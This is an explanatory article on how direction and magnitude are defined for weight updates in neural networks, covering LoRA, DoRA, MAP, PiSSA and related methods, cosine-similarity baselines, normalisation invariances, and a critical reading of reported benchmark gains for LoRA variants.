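# Direction and magnitude in weight editing, task arithmetic and low-rank fine-tuning

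## What direction and magnitude mean for a change in weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that fill its matrices. The usual way to change them is more training, but there are shortcuts. People add the difference between two models' weights to a third model, subtract such a difference to weaken a behaviour, or compute a small correction to one matrix that changes a single learned fact. Each method produces a set of numbers to add to the old weights. The direction of this change is which weights move and in what proportion, and its magnitude is how far they move.

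Developers need to know whether an edit's effect depends on its direction alone or also on its magnitude. Suppose an edit makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If only direction matters, the developer can choose the magnitude afterwards without much care. Otherwise, the same edit may do nothing at one magnitude and badly damage the model at another.

The question of what direction and magnitude mean came from work on activations, the vectors that a network computes while it processes an input. Researchers in that area often treat a direction as a concept and the length along it as the concept's strength. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes attention, the step in which a language model compares words with one another, with the angle between two vectors determining how well they match and their lengths determining how strongly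 the match counts.

Direction and magnitude have no settled meaning for a change in weights. Published work separates the two in at least four ways, and these can give different results for the same edit.

### Weight matrices and their updates

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x, a list of k numbers, into an output vector Wx, a list of d numbers. Column j of W is the output for an input that has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, and every output is a weighted sum of the columns. Some papers write xW instead, which swaps the roles of rows and columns. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, d can be 12,288, and a square matrix of that size has about 151 million weights.

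Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. It replaces the weights W with new weights W′, and the difference Δ = W′ − W is the weight update.

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The same calculation over all the entries of a matrix gives the Frobenius norm, the usual measure of a matrix's size. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

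The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-one matrix is one column times one row, so whatever input it receives, its output is a multiple of that one column. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the singular vectors v₁, v₂, …. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of the pieces. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

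Rank matters here because of LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, now a very common way to fine-tune large models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights W₀ and trained only an update of low rank:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the update is zero when training begins. For fixed A and B, the constant α scales the update's magnitude but not its direction. Its effect is less simple during training. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, Hu and colleagues found that tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate (the size of the training steps), so they set α once and did not tune it.

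On GPT-3, with r = 4 and only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the file to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Very low ranks were enough for the tasks Hu and colleagues tried. Accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4 percent with r = 1 and 73.5 percent with r = 64. They did not expect very low ranks to be enough for every task, such as one in a language that the original training had not used.

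### Four ways to split a change

*DoRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes each column of the weight matrix W as a length times a unit vector and trains the two separately. It compares the weights before and after fine-tuning using two averages over the columns. ΔM is the average absolute change in column length, and ΔD is the average of one minus the cosine between the old column and the new one. These averages measure how the columns' lengths and directions change, not the length or direction of the update itself.

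A column with two entries is enough to show the difference. The column (3, 4) has length 5. Three updates do the following to it:

| Update | Length of the update | New length of the column | Turn of the column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 6 | none |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 5.10 | 11.3° |
| (−1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 5.39 | 21.8° |

The update (0.6, 0.8) points along the column, so it changes only the column's length (ΔM is 1 and ΔD is 0). The update (−0.8, 0.6) has the same length but is perpendicular to the column, so nearly all of it goes into turning the column (ΔM is 0.10 and ΔD is 0.02). Two updates of the same length can therefore differ in whether they change a weight column's magnitude or mostly its direction.

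The last row causes confusion. The update (−1.6, 1.2) has the same direction as (−0.8, 0.6) and twice the magnitude, but doubling it mostly turns the column further. The difference can therefore be correctly described as a change in the magnitude of the update or in the direction of the weights.

Si, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, flatten the matrix into **one long vector** because they saw no good reason to define its direction by column rather than by row. The magnitude is the Frobenius norm of the matrix, and the direction is the matrix divided by that norm. Their method scales the original weights and the update separately to length one and trains one multiplier for each. Work on task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning) uses the same definition but joins all of a model's matrices into one vector. This is the simplest of the four definitions and the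 coarsest, since a single length cannot show whether the change is in one column or spread over thousands.

Singular value decomposition splits an update into several directions, each with its own strength. Hu and colleagues used this split to study how an update relates to the matrix it modifies. In the 48th layer of GPT-3, the matrix that computes attention queries had norm 61.95, and its LoRA update with r = 4 had norm 6.91. The part of the original matrix that lay in the update's directions had norm 0.32, compared with 0.02 for four random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest directions. They concluded that the update amplifies features that the model already had but did not emphasise, by a factor of more than twenty (6.91/0.32).

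That factor compares two sizes. It doesn't establish that the update and the original matrix have the same sign or pattern within the shared directions, so "amplifies" is an interpretation, though a natural one. Treating each matrix as one long vector gives a different picture of the same update. The cosine between the update and the original matrix is at most 0.32/61.95, or about 0.005, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The update turns the flattened matrix by about 6.4 degrees and lengthens it by only about 0.6 percent, so by this definition it is almost purely a change of direction.

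The higher-rank update also had the smaller magnitude in these measurements, at 3.57 for r = 64 compared with 6.91 for r = 4.

**By what the update reads and writes.** For a rank-one update the decomposition has a single term, Δ = σuvᵀ, and its effect on an input x is

Δx = σ(v·x)u

For an input x, the update adds the vector u to the output, scaled by σ and by v·x, the amount of x that lies along v. If x is perpendicular to v, the update doesn't change the output. Rank-one edits, which change one fact by altering one matrix, depend on getting both vectors right. If only v is wrong, the edit adds the intended content for the wrong inputs, and if only u is wrong, it adds the wrong content for the right inputs. A single cosine between two whole updates doesn't show which of these errors occurred. The size of the effect depends on v·x as well as σ, so it varies with the input.

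LoRA works the same way but takes r readings of the input instead of one. *BaLoRA* (2026) calls A the reduction matrix and B the reconstruction matrix. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B builds the change in the output from them. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out that two inputs that give the same r numbers must receive the same change, however much they differ otherwise.

### How large a cosine has to be

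Most cosines reported in studies of weight updates look small. Whether 0.05 is actually small depends on the typical cosine between random vectors, which is close to zero in high dimensions.

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. If the axes are rotated so that one vector points along the first axis, the cosine equals the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, which gives a typical coordinate size of about 1/√d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a similar derivation. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the chance of an angle differing from 90 degrees by more than a given amount falls exponentially as the dimension grows.

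The cosine between random high-dimensional vectors usually falls in a narrow band around zero. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that in 8,129 dimensions 99.9 percent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.036 and 0.036. *Orthogonalising gradients to speed up neural network optimisation* (2022) suggests 4/√d as a threshold, which is 0.04 for vectors with 10,000 entries, so a cosine of 0.1 between two such vectors is far above chance. For a flattened GPT-3 matrix with 151 million entries, the typical random cosine is about 0.00008. The same reasoning predicts the 0.02 that Hu and colleagues measured for random directions. Four reading directions and four writing directions make sixteen combinations, each of which picks up about 61.95/12,288 from the matrix, for a combined norm of 0.02.

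This baseline can be too low for real updates, which are not random draws from the whole space and may share structure that raises the expected cosine. The cosine between two rank-one updates is the product of the cosine between their input directions and the cosine between their output directions. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two unrelated rank-one updates typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. If they have the same input direction but unrelated output directions, the cosine is typically about 0.016, some sixty times higher. A cosine well above 1/√d therefore shows that two updates share something, but what they share may be uninteresting.

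A low cosine does not prove that two things have nothing in common. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gives the extreme case, in which a vector has a cosine of only 1/√n with each of n perpendicular vectors, even though those vectors span the entire space and the vector lies wholly within it. Comparing singular vectors one pair at a time can therefore miss an overlap between the subspaces (the sets of all combinations of those vectors).

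### Where magnitude is a convention

Some measurable lengths in a network can change without affecting what the network computes. In LoRA, for example, doubling B and halving A changes the length of both factors but leaves their product BA the same, so the model behaves identically.

More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A give the same update as B and A (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). G can mix the columns of B, so their directions can also change without changing the update. "The third component" of a LoRA therefore depends on the choice of factors. Kim proves that, depending on this choice, deleting one component can change the update by any amount at or above the update's smallest nonzero singular value. Computing the singular value decomposition of the product BA avoids this problem, because it gives the same components whichever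 factors are used, unless two singular values are equal.

The choice of factors has consequences as soon as somebody handles them separately. Suppose one merges two LoRAs by adding their factors:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The first two terms are the intended updates, and the other two are by-products. Doubling B₁ while halving A₁ doubles one by-product and halves the other. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that several merging options in Hugging Face's widely used software combine the factors in this way, so their results depend on an arbitrary choice of factors. Training also depends on this choice. According to *LoRA Done RITE* (2024), most of the common training algorithms take different steps from two factor pairs that represent the same weights.

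The same freedom exists inside ordinary models. Attention uses the query and key matrices only through their product, so one can scale up the first and scale down the second without changing any output. Kim lists similar pairs elsewhere in the attention and feed-forward layers. He rescaled a small language model this way without changing its predictions, then removed from both versions the attention heads that a gradient-based score ranked as least important. The two versions lost different heads, four out of 22, and one scored 94.84 percent on a sentiment test while the other scored 50.92 percent, which is about chance. However, Kim chose the rescaling to demonstrate the problem. In eight public models he had not rescaled, the norm of one matrix in a pair was at most about 30 percent below its partner's. Updates to the same published model also start from the same scaling, so differences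 in scaling are probably a minor source of error when people compare those updates.

Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with the weights that lead in and out of them, can make the weight matrices look very different without changing the function the network computes. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that this makes distances between independently trained networks nearly meaningless. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights don't have this problem, because fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place. Researchers therefore nearly always compute weight differences between models with a common ancestor.

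Normalisation is the other reason why some changes in the length of weights don't affect a model's output. Most language models contain layers that rescale a vector to a standard size. The most common kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. If it acts on the output Wx, multiplying W by 1.2 multiplies both the vector and the divisor by 1.2, so the change cancels. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) show this in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, and also show that scaling individual weight vectors within the matrix by different amounts does not cancel.

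The position of the normalisation layer also matters. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, observed that nothing cancels if the network normalises only the input to W, as many current models do before their attention layers. Some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, normalise queries and keys after computing them, and there the length does cancel. Tao and colleagues tested this in small models by swapping the lengths of keys between texts without changing their directions. The prediction error (cross-entropy) rose by 0.188 in a standard model and by 0.00012 in one with the extra normalisation.

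Exact cancellation is rare in a full network. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes it in its theory but calls it a strong idealisation, because it fails with biases, residual connections and an unnormalised last layer. With residual connections, each layer adds its output to a running sum. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) notes that when later layers normalise this sum before using it, the matrices that write to it can be rescaled without effect only if they are all rescaled by the same factor.

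Even where the length of a weight vector has no effect on the output, it affects how far an update turns the vector. Ba and colleagues remark that longer weight vectors are harder to turn. The update (−0.8, 0.6), which turned the column (3, 4) by 11 degrees, turns the column (30, 40) by about 1 degree. The length of an update is therefore informative mainly relative to the length of the weights it modifies. For the GPT-3 query matrix with r = 4, the ratio of these lengths was 11 percent.

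Normalisation cancels a change in the scale of the whole matrix W + Δ, but not of Δ alone unless Δ points the same way as W, because a larger Δ turns the sum further away from W. A multiplier on the update, such as LoRA's α or a task vector's scaling coefficient λ, therefore still has an effect in a normalised network.

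## DoRA: training column length and column direction separately

DoRA adapts an older technique for training networks from scratch. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, took each neuron's weight vector w, which holds one weight for each of the neuron's inputs, and rewrote it as a length g and a separate vector v that supplies only the direction:

w = g v/‖v‖

Training then adjusts g and v in place of w. The network can't represent anything new this way, since every w already has a length and a direction, but w changes differently during training. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which ordinary training uses to change w. The gradient for g is the part of G that lies along w. The gradient for v is the part of G perpendicular to w, multiplied by g/‖v‖.

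A plain gradient step on v is therefore always perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras it makes v longer. A step c times as long as v multiplies v's length by √(1 + c²). A given step turns a longer vector less, so steps that are too large soon reduce their own effect. Salimans and Kingma found that training worked with a much wider range of learning rates. On CIFAR-10, an image-recognition test, weight normalisation sped up training but barely changed the final error, which was 8.46 percent compared with 8.43 percent for ordinary weights.

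### How DoRA works

Liu and colleagues applied the same split to models that have already been through training, with a LoRA update supplying the change of direction:

W′ = m (W₀ + BA)/‖W₀ + BA‖

Here ‖·‖ is the list of column lengths. The formula divides each column of W₀ + BA by its length, then multiplies it by the matching entry of m, which holds one trained length per column.

At the start, B is zero and m holds the column lengths of W₀, so W′ equals W₀. Training changes m, A and B and leaves W₀ frozen. Afterwards the developer can compute W′ once and store it in place of W₀, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. The extra lengths amount to only about 0.01 percent of the model's parameters.

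For the earlier column (3, 4), m starts at 5. If BA adds (0.6, 0.8), which points along the column, the division removes the change and the column stays at (3, 4). If BA adds (−0.8, 0.6), the sum is (2.2, 4.6), with length 5.10, and DoRA scales it back to length 5, giving about (2.16, 4.51). The column has turned by 11.3 degrees, but its length is the same because only m can change it.

DoRA also allows updates that LoRA can't make. Rescaling the columns of a matrix is the same as multiplying it on the right by a diagonal matrix D, so (with I as the identity matrix) the total update is

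W′ − W₀ = BAD + W₀(D − I)

The first term has rank at most r, but the second can have full rank. If DoRA beats LoRA at the same r, the reason could be either the separation of length from direction or this extra term.

### Columns in the paper, rows in the software

In Liu and colleagues' formula, m has one entry per column of W, and each column holds the weights that one input sends to all the outputs. Common software instead computes one length per row, which means one per output. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026) note this about Hugging Face's PEFT library and torchtune in *Scaling DoRA*. PyTorch's source code for torchtune and NVIDIA's documentation page *bridge.peft.dora layers* show the same choice.

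In *DoRA's Magnitude Vector*, Bakshi (2025) traced how PEFT computes these lengths. A comment in the code describes the norm as "column-wise", but for a key matrix with 576 inputs and 192 outputs, the code produces 192 lengths, one per output. A tutorial by Sebastian Raschka produces one length per input. The mix-up probably comes from notation, because the weights of one output form a column when a layer computes xW and a row when it computes Wx.

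Scaling a column of the matrix multiplies one input, while scaling a row multiplies one output, so the two versions are different methods. The row version is closer to weight normalisation, which gives each neuron one length. Bakshi proposed training and comparing both versions but did not do so. The geometry below is the same for rows and columns.

### The measurements that motivated DoRA

Liu and colleagues designed DoRA after comparing full fine-tuning (which trains all the weights) with LoRA on VL-BART, a vision-language model that they fine-tuned on four image-text tasks. At four points in training, they measured the average change in column length (ΔM) and column direction (ΔD) in each layer's query and value matrices. For the query matrices, the correlation between ΔM and ΔD was −0.62 with full fine-tuning, +0.83 with LoRA and −0.31 with DoRA. The value matrices showed similar patterns.

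"DoRA: Weight-Decomposed Low-Rank Adaptation" concludes that LoRA changes column length and direction in proportion, whereas full fine-tuning can change one a lot and the other only a little. The paper suggests that learning both at once may be too complex for LoRA, so DoRA trains length separately and uses LoRA only for direction.

The positive correlation doesn't support this conclusion, because simple geometry predicts it. Suppose an update is perpendicular to a column w and turns it by an angle θ. The old column, the update and the new column form a right-angled triangle, so the new length is ‖w‖/cos θ. The length has grown by ‖w‖(1/cos θ − 1), and the directional change is 1 − cos θ. For this one column, then,

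ΔM = ‖w‖ ΔD/(1 − ΔD)

which is close to ‖w‖ ΔD when the change is small. The update (−0.8, 0.6) to the column (3, 4) has a ΔD of 0.0194. Five times that is 0.097, and the column's length actually grew by 0.099.

Perpendicular updates of different sizes therefore lie near a rising line with slope ‖w‖. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Real updates have some component along the column, and even a small one can matter, because it changes the column's length in proportion to the update's size, while the perpendicular part changes it in proportion to the square of that size. But at a given angle, longer updates will still mostly raise both ΔM and ΔD. Updates usually grow during training, so measurements from four points in training should show ΔM and ΔD rising together unless something else intervenes. LoRA's correlation of +0.83 between them therefore need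 not indicate a weakness.

Among updates of the same size, those that lie more along their columns change column length more and direction less, which produces a negative correlation. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on whether the measured updates differ mainly in size or mainly in their angle to the columns. The −0.62 for full fine-tuning suggests that the angle varied considerably between layers or over time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlation is negative because the original weights already contain most of what the new task needs, so a large change in either length or direction is enough. They did not test this explanation, and the correlation alone can't show that variation in the angle helps a model learn.

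DoRA's own correlation of −0.31 is weak evidence too. DoRA has separate parameters for length, which loosen the link between the two measures whether or not it learns better. Resembling full fine-tuning is also not always an advantage. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, Liu and colleagues report average scores of 66.5 for full fine-tuning, 66.9 for LoRA and 67.6 for DoRA.

### The gradient argument and the version people use

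The other argument for DoRA comes straight from weight normalisation. If G is now the gradient with respect to a column of W′, the gradient for the matching column v of W₀ + BA is

(m/‖v‖)(G − the part of G along v)

As before, this rescales the gradient and projects it away from the current weights. Salimans and Kingma had argued that both effects make optimisation easier, and Liu and colleagues expected the low-rank update to benefit likewise. They also used the gradients to explain DoRA's negative correlation, arguing that of two updates with the same length, the one closer to the column's direction changes m more and turns the column less. This claim is true, but it depends entirely on the assumption of equal length, and under that assumption the same trade-off holds for full fine-tuning and LoRA.

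Computing the projection takes extra memory during training, so Liu and colleagues proposed treating ‖W₀ + BA‖ as a constant when computing gradients. The formula for W′ stays the same, but the gradient for v becomes (m/‖v‖)G, which keeps the rescaling but not the projection.

On LLaMA-7B, this cut memory use from 37.3 to 28.2 gigabytes, and average accuracy went from 78.3 to 78.1 percent. On VL-BART, the score went from 77.3 to 77.4. These differences are probably noise, since the paper lists rank-32 DoRA on LLaMA-7B at 78.4 in two tables and 78.1 in two others. Liu and colleagues used the lower-memory version in their main experiments, so the projection can't explain the gains they reported. In that version, training can even push BA along a column, and the division immediately cancels the effect.

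The remaining factor, m/‖v‖, may be very close to 1. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova measured it in a rank-128 DoRA adapter (the trained m, A and B) for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. Across 1.77 million values, the mean was about 1 and the standard deviation about 0.0015. Every value was within about 0.4 percent of 1, so a careless implementation in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, would round the correction (the factor's difference from 1) to zero.

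When the factor is 1, the simplified version's gradient for BA is the ordinary LoRA gradient, and W′ is W₀ + BA. In this adapter, then, the separately trained lengths barely changed the finished matrices beyond what BA had done. The corrections could still have influenced training, and a small rescaling of all of W₀ may not be negligible next to a small update. This is also only one adapter. Still, it is hard to see how corrections this small would produce a gain of several points.

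### The original scores

Liu and colleagues' main test of DoRA used eight commonsense benchmarks with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. They trained each model on the combined training sets and averaged its accuracy over the eight benchmarks. These models are now several generations old, and the scores are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | LoRA | DoRA, same rank | DoRA, half the rank |
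| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 78.4 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.8 | 85.2 | 85.0 |

DoRA outperformed LoRA in every comparison, even with half the rank. On LLaMA2-7B, DoRA did better with half of LoRA's rank than with the same rank as LoRA, so LoRA was probably not limited by its rank.

The comparison was uneven, though. For LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, Liu and colleagues copied the LoRA scores from *LLM-Adapters*, a 2023 paper by Zhiqiang Hu and colleagues. For the two newer models, they ran LoRA themselves with that paper's settings, but they adjusted the learning rate for DoRA. In the notes to their published code, they list LoRA on LLaMA-7B at 76.3 instead of 74.7, which would reduce DoRA's lead from 3.7 points to 2.1. They also advise starting DoRA with a slightly lower learning rate than LoRA's.

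The scores at other ranks suggest that some of the LoRA runs simply failed. On LLaMA-7B, Liu and colleagues report these averages:

| Rank | LoRA | DoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 39.5 | 61.9 |
| 8 | 40.7 | 77.9 |
| 16 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| 32 | 74.7 | 78.4 |
| 64 | 65.8 | 72.1 |

The DoRA paper takes the widening gap between DoRA and LoRA at low rank as a sign of DoRA's greater learning capacity. But the rank-4 LoRA scored 2.3 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions on which guessing would get about half right. A model with too little capacity should score near chance, so this one had more likely stopped giving usable answers. LoRA also got worse when the rank rose from 32 to 64, with its score on one four-option test falling from 78.1 to 17.6 percent, which a lack of capacity can't explain either. DoRA had milder failures of its own at ranks 4 and 64. These figures probably reflect which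 method's training broke down at the chosen settings more than what each could learn.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained both column length and direction in the query, key and value matrices of LLaMA-7B, but only length in the rest. This version scored 77.5, against 78.1 for standard DoRA, with less than half the trained parameters. Most of the directional updates outside attention were therefore dispensable. It is less clear whether training the other lengths helped, because the comparison has no run that trained the same attention matrices and kept the other lengths fixed.

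### What later methods changed

Several later methods keep DoRA's idea but separate length from direction differently. BoRA, which Si and colleagues describe briefly, rescales rows as well as columns, so it can adjust both the inputs and the outputs of a matrix. This avoids choosing between the paper's version of DoRA and the software's.

BiDoRA keeps DoRA's split but optimises length and direction separately, with one optimisation problem nested inside the other, in the hope of making them less entangled. Si and colleagues tried a simpler, stepwise form of separate training with their own method, MAP, on LLaMA3-8B. It averaged 85.8 percent, the same as joint training, but took longer.

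MAP itself drops columns and treats each matrix as one long vector:

W′ = α W₀/‖W₀‖ + β BA/‖BA‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, and α and β are the two trained multipliers. Si and colleagues' objection to defining direction by column is fair for the printed formula. It is less fair for the software, which defines direction by row, because each row holds the weights that produce one output and is therefore a natural unit.

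MAP's β sets the length of the update, which is roughly how far the weights move in a given direction, whereas DoRA's m sets the length of each column in the finished weights. Doubling BA therefore leaves MAP's update unchanged but turns DoRA's columns further.

MAP scored 78.8 on LLaMA-7B and 85.8 on LLaMA3-8B at rank 32, slightly above DoRA's 78.4 and 85.2. At rank 4 on LLaMA-7B the gap was much larger, 75.9 to 61.9. Si and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier papers, so this gap includes the effect of the failed low-rank runs. Still, MAP's 75.9 shows that rank 4 was enough to do reasonably well on these tests. MAP also trained faster than DoRA. On one language task, an epoch took 74 minutes with LoRA, 80 with MAP and 118 with DoRA.

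DeLoRA also controls the strength of its low-rank update directly, by normalising the update's components and using a separate number to limit the size of their sum. Training can then change the update's direction without its magnitude growing past that limit.

Orthogonal fine-tuning goes to the other extreme and keeps the length of every column fixed. It multiplies W₀ by an orthogonal matrix R, such as a rotation, so W′ = RW₀. ΔM is therefore zero however far the columns turn, and the angles between columns and the length of the whole matrix also stay the same. Row lengths can change, however, because R mixes the rows, so whether the method preserves magnitudes depends on whether they are measured by column or by row. Si and colleagues credit orthogonal fine-tuning with good results on image generators, which suggests that these models can be adapted without changing column lengths.

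Diep, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *DoRAN*, were worried about DoRA's division. If BA nearly cancels a column of W₀, then ‖v‖ is close to zero and the factor m/‖v‖ becomes huge, which can wreck training. They added a trained positive number τ to the denominator:

W′ = m (W₀ + BA)/(‖W₀ + BA‖ + τ)

This keeps the factor bounded and keeps some of the gradient along v, which the full DoRA gradient removes. With τ at zero the method is DoRA, and with a very large τ it behaves like LoRA with an overall rescaling.

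The danger exists in principle, but the Qwen2-VL adapter showed no sign of it, since m/‖v‖ stayed close to 1. The argument about the missing part of the gradient applies only to DoRA with its full gradient, because the memory-saving version never removes that part. Diep and colleagues report that DoRAN beats both LoRA and DoRA on vision and language tests. However, the complete method also generates A and B with small auxiliary networks that the query and value matrices share, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of τ alone.

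Yeafi, Hasan and Islam (2026), in *ChainDoRA*, kept the split between length and direction but made the directional part smaller. They build A and B from a chain of small arrays, known as a tensor train, and normalise by row. At rank 32 on LLaMA-7B, this cut the number of trained parameters from 57.0 million with DoRA to 5.35 million. They trained ChainDoRA, LoRA and DoRA on the same 15,119 examples with matched settings and tested them on seven of the eight commonsense benchmarks. ChainDoRA averaged 72.30 percent, LoRA 69.88 and DoRA 69.39. DoRA had earlier led LoRA on this model, but here, with less training data, it trailed by half a point. Later comparisons that tune each method's learning rate are a better test.

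## Whether low-rank methods differ in direction or only in step size

DoRA is one of dozens of LoRA variants whose designers report better scores than plain LoRA. They often credit the gains to training the weights in better directions. Another possible explanation is that plain LoRA's update was too small at the settings chosen for the comparison, and the variant made it larger. In that case, raising LoRA's learning rate would work just as well.

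### The case for magnitude

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argue that the size of the update is the main driver of LoRA's performance. They measure the magnitude of an n × m update Δ by its average squared entry:

ν = ‖Δ‖²/(mn)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, so doubling the update quadruples ν. In DoRA, magnitude instead means the length of each weight column, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Update size could explain most reported gains even if it were worth giving column length its own parameter.

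The size of a LoRA update depends on the learning rate, the scaling factor in front of BA, and the size of A's and B's initial values. Zhang and colleagues prove that these settings are partly interchangeable. If a developer using Adam doubles A's initial values and learning rate and halves the scaling factor, A is twice as large at every training step but the update is the same. (With plain gradient descent, A's learning rate has to be quadrupled instead.) In standard LoRA, B starts at zero, so it has no initial values to rescale, and quadrupling the scaling factor has the same effect as quadrupling B's learning rate. Of two published methods, rsLoRA changes the scaling factor and LoRA+ changes B's learning rate. The proof ignores a small constant in Adam, but the matched settings produced the same loss curves in a small test network.

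The next step is to show that LoRA's updates grow slowly. Zhang and colleagues assume that each gradient is random, with independent entries that average zero, and that the learning rate is small. Under full fine-tuning, the update is then a random walk, and ν grows in proportion to the number of steps. LoRA's ν grows at that rate multiplied by

k₁ = r(mσ_A⁴ + nσ_B⁴)

where σ_A and σ_B are the typical sizes of the starting entries of A and B. For standard LoRA this comes to r/m. With r = 16 and m = 4,096, ν grows 256 times more slowly than under full fine-tuning, so the update is one-sixteenth as long. Because of the fourth powers, doubling the starting values makes ν grow sixteen times faster.

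These assumptions are strong. A model whose gradients were purely random would learn nothing, and real gradients point in partly similar directions from one step to the next, which makes updates grow faster than a random walk. Assuming a small learning rate lets Zhang and colleagues drop a term that grows with the square of the number of steps, so the formula describes early training best. They derive it for plain gradient descent but train their language models with a version of Adam. This difference seems harmless, since a rough calculation for Adam's first step gives the same factor of one-sixteenth.

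The bigger problem is that the derivation shows only that LoRA makes small updates at a given learning rate, not that larger updates are better. Zhang and colleagues also prove that some error must remain if A and B are too small for the update to reach the best weights. But an update of the right length in the wrong direction misses the best weights too.

### PiSSA and the sine-wave test

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory, and the main one concerns PiSSA, a 2024 method by Meng, Wang and Zhang. PiSSA splits the original matrix W into its singular vectors and values, moves the r strongest pieces into A and B, and freezes the rest:

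A₀ = √S_r V_rᵀ, B₀ = U_r √S_r

S_r holds the r largest singular values, and U_r and V_r hold the matching singular vectors. The model's output is unchanged at the start of training. PiSSA's good scores are usually attributed to training the most important directions in W, but these directions also have the largest singular values, so A and B start out large and the update grows quickly.

To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues built LoRAM, which keeps roughly PiSSA's starting size but not its directions. LoRAM fills A and B with fixed sine waves, the same for every matrix of a given shape. The only information it takes from W is the average squared weight, which sets the size.

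They trained LLaMA-2-7B with each method and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on the eight commonsense benchmarks used for DoRA:

| Method | Change from LoRA | GSM8K, r = 16 | GSM8K, r = 128 | Commonsense, r = 16 | Commonsense, r = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | none | 31.5 | 40.3 | 66.6 | 73.6 |
| MiLoRA | starts from W's weakest pieces | 29.7 | 39.8 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
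| PiSSA | starts from W's strongest pieces | 37.7 | 51.5 | 73.7 | 77.3 |
| LoRAM | starts from large sine waves | 40.3 | 51.1 | 75.2 | 77.8 |
| rsLoRA | scaling factor √r instead of 1 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 73.2 | 77.0 |

Sine waves did about as well as the strongest directions in W. The rsLoRA row is arguably better evidence, because rsLoRA changes only one multiplier in LoRA and still achieves nearly all of PiSSA's gain.

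Zhang and colleagues then scaled the sine waves to match the starting size of each of four other methods. Averaged over four maths and coding tests at two ranks, replacing PiSSA's directions lowered the score from 25.0 to 24.3, and replacing MiLoRA's made no real difference. The exception was LoRA-GA, which takes its starting directions from the gradient on the training data. Replacing those directions lowered its average from 27.4 to 23.6 and its GSM8K score at r = 16 from 45.7 to 30.9, slightly below plain LoRA.

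They answer that LoRA-GA's directions produce the largest possible gradients for A and B, so its advantage still comes from magnitude. This concedes a good deal, because it means the size of the update depends on its initial direction. A better answer is their result with the scaling factor raised to √r, where LoRAM scored 52.1 at r = 16 and LoRA-GA scored 51.5, so a larger multiplier made up for the lack of LoRA-GA's directions.

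LoRAM sets only the starting directions. Training then moves A and B in whatever directions the gradient gives. The test suggests that developers don't need to choose a special starting direction, but it doesn't suggest that the direction of the finished update is unimportant.

Zhang and colleagues also ran all of these methods at one learning rate, 0.00002, which they took from PiSSA's experiments. If small updates were LoRA's only disadvantage, a higher learning rate should remove it.

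### Tuning every method

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Rate Matters*. They first surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants, including DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA and LoRA-GA, on four models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, though they used only four of the variants on the two Llama-2 models (7 and 13 billion). On maths with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. In the other main comparisons the spread was between 0.4 and 1.8 points, and the widest gap at any rank was 2.15.

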